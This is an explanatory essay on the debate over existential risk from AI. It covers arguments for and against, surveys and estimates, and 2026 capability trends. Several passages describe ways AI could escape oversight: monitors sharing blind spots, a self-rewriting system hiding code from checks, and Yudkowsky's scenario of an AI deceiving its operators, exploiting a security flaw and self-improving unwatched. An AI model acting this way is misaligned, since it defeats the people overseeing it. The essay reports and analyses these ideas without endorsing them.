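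Bengio, who moderated the exchange, ended it with a similar worry. As machines and organizations gain power, the cleverer ones find it easier to exploit flaws in their objectives, and each flaw does more damage, so people have less time to react. He also suggested that the two sides might disagree mainly about acceptable risk. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not be. The overall risk depends on how often people take it. If each new system had a separate 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance that a hundred of them would all be safe is about 90%.

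### Machines that police machines

As a last resort, LeCun proposed using other machines for defence. He argued that if a superintelligent machine turned out badly, a second one built solely to neutralize it "will win every time", given similar computing resources, because specialized machines beat general ones. He compared such systems to a police force with authority only over AI. Zador similarly imagined "protector robots" at least as well armed as the coffee robot. The argument is more plausible if many companies and governments own powerful AI, since other machines would then be nearly as capable as a rogue one.

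His confidence seems to conflict with another of his points. To show that people could physically attack a superintelligent machine, he noted that a virus can kill a person although it is infinitely less intelligent. But if an attacker can defeat a more intelligent defender, a police machine might not be able to protect people from a rogue machine of equal intelligence.

LeCun also proposed that AI systems could set and check the objectives of other AI systems. He had in mind a training method in which one network produces outputs, such as images, and another tries to tell them from real ones. Bengio replied that networks used as judges tend to be biased. If the judge stops learning, the other network may end up producing only one kind of output that the judge rates as real.

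Using several AI monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three monitors misses one dangerous action in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one in a thousand. If similar training gives them the same blind spot, all three may miss the same one in ten. Three copies of one model are therefore little better than one. Monitors from rival companies may also share blind spots, because the companies use similar methods and train on much of the same text.

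The other worry is who controls the machines. Russell called Zador's idea "frankly terrifying", and Bengio took this to mean that the armed defenders might have the wrong aims. Bengio also asked how anyone could guarantee that no one would release a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed for power. That becomes harder to guarantee as more people have powerful AI. Even if a balance between AI systems kept any one of them from taking over, it might not leave people in charge.

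### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the tool view into a general account of AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that this doesn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They call AI "normal" in a sense that also covers electricity and the internet, and contrast this view with treating AI as a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

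Their main reason is that inventions take a long time to change the world. Someone has to turn a new method into a useful product, and then organizations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for instance, needed decades to reorganize production around electric motors. This is a stronger form of gradualism than Schmidt's because it doesn't require AI research to be slow. Even if models improve quickly, people have time to find faults in them while hospitals, courts and companies work out how to use them.

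Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organization, STABL. They still hold that the pace will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on progress in AI itself. They reject the view that superintelligence would overcome these limits, and they attribute that view to many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics.

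The restatement puts more emphasis on how much AI might advance. It describes advanced AI as transformative and likely to keep improving quickly, and it treats the automation of AI research by AI as a serious possibility. Kapoor and colleagues have begun to test this possibility by having AI agents attempt open-ended research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' first papers, and Kapoor and colleagues see "a growing chasm" between open-ended research and tasks whose results are easy to check.

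Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who want to keep institutions as they are. Pinker treats slow clinical trials as a limit on what AI can achieve, whereas they want to ask how testing could become faster. This is in tension with the earlier argument, because successful reforms would shorten the delays that give people time to notice faults. Their answer is a broad set of defences centred on the resilience of society, with giving AI the right aims as only one part.

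Resilience is a good defence against failures a society can recover from, but defenders of the five-step argument worry about irreversible ones. They would add that institutions delay only those who need their cooperation. A drug company has to wait for a regulator's approval, but a program that copied itself onto rented computers would not. Narayanan and Kapoor's account therefore applies better to AI that people choose to adopt than to AI that has already escaped their control.

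### Answers instead of actions

If AI can be a tool, people could decide to build only tools. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed a version of this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some of the services would develop new ones. Together they might greatly exceed human ability, even though none of them had a long-term goal of its own. In that case, step 2 would be true and step 4 might still be false.

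Bengio now advocates something similar. In 2019, he thought it reasonable to expect that people would eventually learn to give machines the right aims, though he wasn't sure. By 2026, he was arguing that instructing AI systems to be helpful and harmless is not enough, partly because of how they behave in laboratory tests. Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) summarizes his alternative, "Scientist AI", which would understand and predict the world without goals or intentions. He compares it to the laws of physics.

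People could also use such a system as a safeguard on AI systems that do act. An agent would propose an action, the predictor would estimate how likely it was to hurt someone, and a simple program would block the action if the estimate was too high. Unlike LeCun's police machines, the predictor would have no goals that could go wrong, provided that its training produced a system without any.

The commercial argument against keeping AI as a tool is that customers want AI that acts. Someone planning a trip wants the AI to book the flights, and a company that has to carry out every AI suggestion by hand will be slower than a competitor whose AI carries them out itself. MIRI notes that the leading AI companies openly aim to build AI that can do anything a human can do, which includes acting.

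It is also easy to turn a predictor into an agent. LeCun's planner consists of a model that predicts the results of actions, a target, and a search for actions that reach the target. A sufficiently good Scientist AI would supply the model, and any programmer could add the target and the search. Limiting AI to answering questions would therefore require every capable developer to refrain from building agents. Using the predictor as a guard would require less restraint, since companies could still sell agents, but they would have to accept delays and refusals when the predictor checks an agent's actions.

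## Which steps the disagreement turns on

LeCun expects machines to overtake people and Pinker thinks the idea makes little sense, yet both conclude that people will stay in charge. The table compares their positions with several others. A dash means the step plays little part in that person's argument.

| | 1. Intelligence is information processing | 2. Machines pass the human level | 3. Intelligence brings power | 4. Conflicting aims, no correction | 5. Permanent loss |
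|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Russell | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts for machines with fixed objectives | accepts for the same machines |
| Searle | rejects | — | — | rejects | — |
| Landgrebe and Smith | reject | reject | — | — | — |
| Thorstad | — | doubts | — | — | doubts |
| Pinker | accepts | rejects | doubts | rejects | rejects |
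| LeCun | accepts | accepts | doubts | rejects | rejects |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | — | doubt | doubt | reject | doubt |

The table's single-word entries leave out some differences. On step 2, Thorstad doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, but this doubt does not extend to slow progress past the human level. Searle rejects step 1 as an account of thinking but allows that a machine might perform as well as a thinker. The table still shows that no single discovery would settle the matter. If a machine surpassed people at everything, Pinker would have to give up one objection, but LeCun would give up none, because he already expects machines to surpass people.

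### Taking interviews apart

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the kinds of claim that divide people who argue about AI. They used nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Its guests include many prominent AI researchers, company founders and critics, and the interviews usually last two or three hours.

Two language models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, separately summarized what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, picked out the conclusions, and listed the premises that supported each one. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and settled on a final one. The models labelled each premise as a definition, a claim about present or past facts, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgment. They also added premises that a guest had left unstated but the argument needed.

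Of the 1,943 conclusions, 209 were about existential risk: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. They classified 82% of these pairs as conclusions that one person could not consistently hold together. They then identified the premises that clashed, and labelled a clash a "root" if it did not depend on another clash.

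Causal claims made up about 29% of the premises in these arguments but 40% of the root disagreements. Forecasts made up 11% of the premises and 26% of the root disagreements, while factual claims made up 39% of the premises and only 19% of the root disagreements. Value judgments made up 11% of the root disagreements and definitions about 4%. So the speakers mostly disagreed about what causes what and what will happen, and rarely about what intelligence is or whether extinction would be bad.

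The same method gave a different result for the debate about AI companions, where values caused a third of the disagreements. This is some evidence that the method can detect a clash of values, although the sample on companions was small.

Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments by causal story. The leading pessimistic story, in which a superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for people, appeared in 14 arguments by 12 speakers. On the optimistic side, ten speakers saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Only six arguments relied on the claim that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed by people rather than by evolution. Optimists on this podcast therefore doubted step 2 more often than they raised LeCun's and Pinker's main objection to step 4. Some of the interviews are eight years old, and speakers who made near-term forecasts in 2018 may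 not repeat them now.

### LeCun against Yampolskiy

One comparison is between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely. They appeared in separate episodes, so the models compared two monologues rather than a conversation.

LeCun argued that catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. He said engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did jet engines, and he expects the first step to be systems as smart as a cat. He also argued that good systems can fight rogue ones, and that a person's own AI assistant will block another AI's attempts to manipulate them, much as a spam filter blocks spam.

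Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a hundred years or more. Mathematical checks can come close to certainty but never reach it, and a system that rewrites itself could store parts of its code where nobody is checking. The models added his unstated premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

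The models found seven clashes, three of which are root disagreements. The first is about a forecast. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, while Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving, modify themselves and ally with malicious people. Four other clashes depend on this one, including the clash between the jet engine and perpetual motion machine analogies. The second root disagreement is about whether good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. The third is about whether the historical pattern of people finding a countermeasure to each new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable.

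The second and third roots can be combined, since both set LeCun against Yampolskiy's premise that existential risks allow no second chance. LeCun has no reason to deny that premise, which is true of extinction almost by definition. His argument requires only that smaller failures come first and teach engineers enough to prevent the fatal one. The first root is also less of a contradiction than it seems, because AI could improve gradually and still end up rewriting itself.

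Even the two conclusions may be compatible. Yampolskiy says that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, and LeCun says that the risk is manageable. Both are true of aeroplanes, for example. The dispute is about how much risk would remain without a guarantee, and neither argument, as the models extracted it, includes a figure for that.

The roots of disagreement are quite different in a second comparison, between the investor Marc Andreessen and Yudkowsky. Andreessen called the argument for existential risk unfalsifiable. He also called it incoherent, because it involves a machine that could destroy the world but that a bug could derail. Yudkowsky described a specific sequence in which an AI deceives its operators, finds a security flaw, reaches the internet and improves itself where nobody is watching. The models labelled the first root of this disagreement "factual", but it concerns what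 counts as evidence. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their five categories do not include a separate one for this. Some of the 19% they count as factual may therefore be disputes that no measurement could settle.

The study is also limited to one podcast, whose host chose the guests. About three-quarters of the conclusions rest on at least one premise that the models inferred. Speakers left definitions and value judgments unstated more often than other kinds of premise, so the low figures for them depend most on the models' inferences. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they worked from the models' summaries of 30 interviews and did not check the later search for clashes. Koçak and colleagues also do not try to judge whether any premise is true, and a causal claim that divides many speakers may still have an answer.

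### When opponents talk to each other

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, reports a Forecasting Research Institute study that brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group were experts on the subject, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. After long discussions, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

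The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that learning the answer would narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point.

Koçak and colleagues point out that both projects traced the disagreement mainly to causal models and forecasts, not to moral conflict. This finding is more credible because the two projects used such different methods. Koçak and colleagues also expect disputes about forecasts to ease as evidence accumulates, but the adversarial collaboration gives less reason to expect this, because much of the disagreement it found was about timing. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe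 harms, the sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Since the two groups roughly agree about the next thousand years and differ mostly about this century, they will not learn much from what happens by 2030.

### How doubts combine

Someone can find each step of an argument fairly convincing and still doubt its conclusion, because all the steps have to be true together. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. One strong doubt can have the same effect as several milder ones, since someone who gives step 4 a 3% chance and is certain of the rest also ends up at 3%.

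The best-known calculation of this kind is in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining or losing power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith estimated the chance that six premises would all come true by 2070.

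| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the flawed systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
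| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, then revised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Both estimates predate ChatGPT and matter now mainly as an example of the method. Small changes in the probabilities of the premises can double the result. Few people could say why 46% is a better estimate than 40%, but if the first five figures were 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the result would be just over 10%.

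The probabilities of the steps can be multiplied as long as each one assumes that the earlier premises are true, as Carlsmith's do. This answers the common objection that the steps are not independent, but people are bad at estimating probabilities this way. Suppose someone considers each question separately and gives a 40% chance that engineers will get an AI's aims wrong and a 40% chance that they will fail to correct it. The product is 16%. But both failures might have the same cause, such as a poor understanding of what happens inside a trained network. If engineers have already got the aims wrong, the chance that they also fail to correct them might be 80%, which would make the product 32%.

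Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about even odds at each, and put his overall chance at 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives three stages probably has some strength the forecaster missed, so his odds at the fourth should rise. Dependence between stages can also lower the overall probability. An AI that did a trillion dollars of damage might frighten governments into action, which would make the next stage less likely.

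Another objection is that the calculation covers only one route to existential catastrophe. A dictator could use a perfectly obedient AI to take permanent control of everyone else, which would be an existential catastrophe even though the AI's aims matched its owner's. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through many small handovers to AI, does not require an AI that seeks power. If three independent routes had chances of 5%, 3% and 2%, the chance of at least one would be about 9.7%. Refuting step 4 would therefore leave part of the danger in place. But adding up routes can lead to the opposite mistake to Silver's, counting one danger several times under different names.

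### Asking the researchers

Most estimates do not come with a calculation. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences, most recently in 2024. According to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the 2024 survey reached 1,580 researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. In answer to one question, over half put the chance of AI leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity at 10% or more. 72% thought that AI safety research should have a higher priority.

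The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, and 1,321 of them answered a question with the same key phrase. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5% and their mean as 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

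Critics have objected to both the question and the sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the question's framing promotes the idea of an existential threat. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four different wordings produced similar results, but all four asked about outcomes of that severity, so this doesn't fully answer the criticism. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) pointed out that only 15% of the people invited had responded, and that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have bothered. AI Impacts notes that few people dropped out after starting. This is some evidence that the topic didn't put off unworried researchers, but it doesn't cover those who never opened the invitation.

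Survey results can depend far more on who answers than on how the question is worded. The audience at a Harvard event on existential risk answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question before the speakers began, and their average answer was about 50%. They had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference.

Definitions of the bad outcome also vary. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" result by 2030 if nothing changed. "Catastrophic" there can mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which humanity would survive, so these estimates aren't directly comparable with those in Grace's surveys.

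### Individual estimates and moods

Individual estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction vary widely. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, September 2026). A safety researcher at Anthropic put it at more than 10% within ten years (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, September 2026). Alexander reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and helped write *AI 2027*, thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone.

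These estimates cover different periods and rest on different assumptions. Ten years is much shorter than the open-ended period Nanda's figure covers. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who also used to work at OpenAI, once gave a 50% chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. That figure assumes step 2, so someone who thought human-level AI only 60% likely would have to reduce it to 30%. In 2026 Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*), but he gave no number.

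Pinker remarks that Alexander's estimate of at least one in five makes extinction by AI more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. One could object that such numbers only express moods, because nobody can build up a record of predicting human extinction. Traders who bet on Rubio, by contrast, lose money if they are wrong, and if a forecaster predicts hundreds of elections, anyone can check whether the events she called 20% likely happened about a fifth of the time.

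Repetition makes the risk estimates look better supported than they are. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the survey question. Kauk warns that their answers are not independent judgments and probably reflect the training data, which includes the published surveys. People who have read the same surveys may also be repeating what they read.

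The complaint is fair when an estimate is a bare figure, but less fair when the estimate comes with reasons. Carlsmith's 5% rests on six premises, and a critic who thinks 40% is too high for the third can say why and work out how the estimate changes. Forecasters can also build a track record by predicting events that are expected to come before a catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues collected questions, with answers due by 2030, that will allow this kind of check, though the participants expect the answers to change their minds only a little.

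## How far AI ability has risen, and whether it rises across the board

Step 2, that machine intelligence will pass the human level, leads to checkable predictions, some of which have recently become outdated quickly. In August 2026 Scientific American reported that the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

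### Proofs and calculations

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. If it is true, the important zeros of the zeta function, the points where the function equals zero, all lie on a single line. In August an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove it and failed, but Anthropic announced that in the process the model had proved that a larger share of the zeros lie on the line than anyone had shown before. TechSpot reported that the human input was largely encouragement, such as telling the model to "keep going".

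An expert did more to guide the November proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which people had tried and failed to prove for 167 years. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes Alpöge's account of steering the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that separate computer checks also confirmed it.

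People had a smaller part in refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that computer scientists had used to argue that many other problems are hard. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n variables that can each be true or false and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to find values that satisfy every condition or show that none exist. Trying every combination can take 2^n attempts. Better methods existed, but the hypothesis was that the exponent would always grow in proportion to n. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted this, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026), and Anthropic's did so separately. Both found algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm with no human input.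 In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes that OpenAI's proof came with a Lean check and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

It can be hard to tell how much of an idea came from people. OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow sometimes predict infinite speeds also passed a Lean check, which establishes that the proof is correct regardless of who had the idea. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning which method he and Alpöge were using on a related one. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denies this.

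Famous proofs are also a biased sample, because nobody announces the problems that a model failed to solve. A fixed set of questions avoids this. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, which would typically take a world expert about a day or less each. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Graders had first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors. People had already turned each problem into a well-defined question, which is often a large part of research.

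In an earlier case, four physicists gave GPT-5.2 Pro a problem they were stuck on, and it proposed an answer (Harvard University, 2026). An internal OpenAI model proved the answer correct after running for 12 hours, and the physicists then spent a week checking the calculations by hand and turning the solution into a paper.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to solve the problems in them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than a human baseline on 96% of the levels. This result is hard to explain as memory of past problems, so it is evidence against the view that such models succeed only at the kinds of problem they have practised. The comparison with people is less certain than the score, because OpenAI set the baseline itself.

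### Work without an answer key

AI models do much worse when nobody can check the result quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asked models to design new tests of AI and had its own staff judge the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, says the staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are consistent with the rejected research papers that Kapoor and colleagues described.

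Part of the cause is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times and a score determines which behaviour becomes more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can calculate the score by checking a proof or running tests on code. No program can check whether a research direction is worth pursuing, and people may need years to find out. So companies can give models millions of practice attempts at mathematics and programming, but not at choosing research directions.

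The same model can be strong on the checkable part of a job and weak on the rest. In August, Alpöge announced a proof, written up with Claude, that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, meaning that complex numbers can serve as consistent coordinates on it. Mathematicians had failed for decades to settle the question. Quanta Magazine quotes the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid, who calls the paper of nearly 100 pages "so poorly written", a fault that a proof checker does not test for.

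OpenAI's internal figures show that AI ability varies widely even within AI research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, but at only 25% of complex programming tasks on inference (running a finished model).

Naam (2026) argues more broadly, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that tests overstate AI's ability. Naam compares two figures: the longest tasks that AI should complete with 80% reliability, as estimated from benchmarks, and the longest it manages in real work at OpenAI and Google. The benchmark estimate for September 2026 is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the OpenAI figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the Google figure (about 9 minutes). For the specific models the companies used, the ratios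 are smaller, at 33 and 41.

Those 12 minutes are compatible with success on nearly half of much longer tasks, because 80% is a demanding standard. It would also be out of reach for any system, however capable, if a quarter of the requests in real work were impossible as stated. Naam discusses this objection and another, that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead. But the comparison shows that people can't infer a model's usefulness in an office directly from its benchmark scores.

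### One ability or many

If ability were one quantity, open-ended work would improve along with everything else. To look for such a quantity, psychologists give many people many tests and calculate how strongly each pair of scores is correlated. If people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a single weighted total of the scores can account for much of the difference between people. This total is called the general factor, or *g*.

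The arithmetic is simple when all the correlations are equal. With k tests and a correlation of r between each pair, the largest factor accounts for a share

(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

of the variation in scores. Ten tests with a correlation of 0.8 give 82%. With no correlation, the share is only 10%, because each test then varies on its own.

Alexander told Pinker that abilities rise together, citing studies that found a general factor in rats, primates and birds. His evidence for AI was that the models that translate best are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in those skills. Studies of language models partly support this. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variation. But *Revealing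 the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) tested 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors fitted better than one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

A common factor is useful for forecasting. Some of the methods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) first use a model's release date or computing power to predict the main component of its scores on many benchmarks. They then use that component to predict how well the model will do as an agent.

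But a factor can predict test scores well without being a single ability. If we tested the brakes, headlights and heaters of cars built between 1920 and 2020, the scores would be closely correlated because newer cars are better on all three, although a good heater does nothing for the brakes. Language models could be similar. Suppose that each model's score on each of ten tests is the sum of its scale (how much data and computing power went into it) and a separate quirk for that test. If the variance of scale is four times that of each quirk, every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8 and one factor accounts for 82% of the variation, even though no skill helps any other. Many models on public leaderboards are also variants of the same few originals, which makes their scores even more closely related.

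Some measures assume a single ability from the start. The research group Epoch AI publishes a widely used index that combines many benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it relies on item response theory, a technique from educational testing. In a typical version, the chance that a model with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b is

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values of θ, a and b that best fit all the known scores. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, but it gives each model only one θ, whatever its strengths and weaknesses. A rising index therefore can't show that ability is one quantity.

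Better evidence comes from changing one part of training and seeing which skills change. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning then accounted for much of the difference in their capability scores, 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. When such training became common, progress sped up on three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined. The exception was WeirdML, an unusual programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on those conditions. If so, some of the apparent rise in general ability reflects improvement in the skills that companies train for.

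However, progress on WeirdML continued at its old pace. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports similar exponential trends in other domains, from very different starting points. Ability therefore seems to rise across the board, but very unevenly. If AI could handle tasks 100 times longer in one domain than in another, and both lengths doubled every seven months, the weaker domain would be almost four years behind. A permanent limit would require the weaker domain to improve more slowly than the stronger one. Naam thinks this is happening, since the real-work figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predicted, but four months is a short period on which to base that conclusion.

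### Whether progress is slowing

METR's main measure of progress is the time horizon. METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete each task in a large set, mostly in software. It then has a model attempt the tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to how long a task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

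An average doesn't show how much a model's success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also compares the models with people new to a project, such as freelancers, who are slower than experienced staff.

According to METR (2026), the original data, released in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months, or growing a little over threefold a year. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year, for the plot that METR replaced in November 2026.

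By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test to measure well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The human times for long tasks were also a weakness, since as of January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November to include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities still follow an exponential trend, but the models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at programming.

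Another measure comes from pretraining, the stage before any reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to predict text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate the model's loss on a passage that was not in the training data. The model gives a probability to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower loss means better prediction.

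In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on code that it had held out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. The typical probability that the models gave to the correct token therefore grew by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown instead.

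The sudden change may have a mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, once it solved the problem, could apply two years of ordinary human research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also reports Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, because the held-out sample is small and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens over that period.

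Broader measures show no matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. A model may predict single tokens much better without using a long chain of reasoning equally well. The sevenfold figure is therefore poor evidence that intelligence is growing seven times faster. But the data show no sign of a plateau either, since models improved rapidly through reinforcement learning from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while loss stayed nearly flat.

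*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, shows that Anthropic's loss curve also falls over time. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, argues that most of the recent growth in ability has come from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outside estimates have usually been too high. This matters for step 2 because a shortage of chips or electricity would not necessarily stop progress that comes from better methods. It would still slow the search for those methods, since researchers need computing power for experiments. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

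Estimates of these gains vary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computing needed for the same ability falls about sixfold each year. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han ran experiments with public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or slightly less than a doubling each year. The experiments were tiny by current standards and left out reinforcement learning and companies' secret methods, so the figure for leading companies is probably higher.

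### How much AI research AI now does

Better methods could come faster if AI helped to find them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system. The company aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

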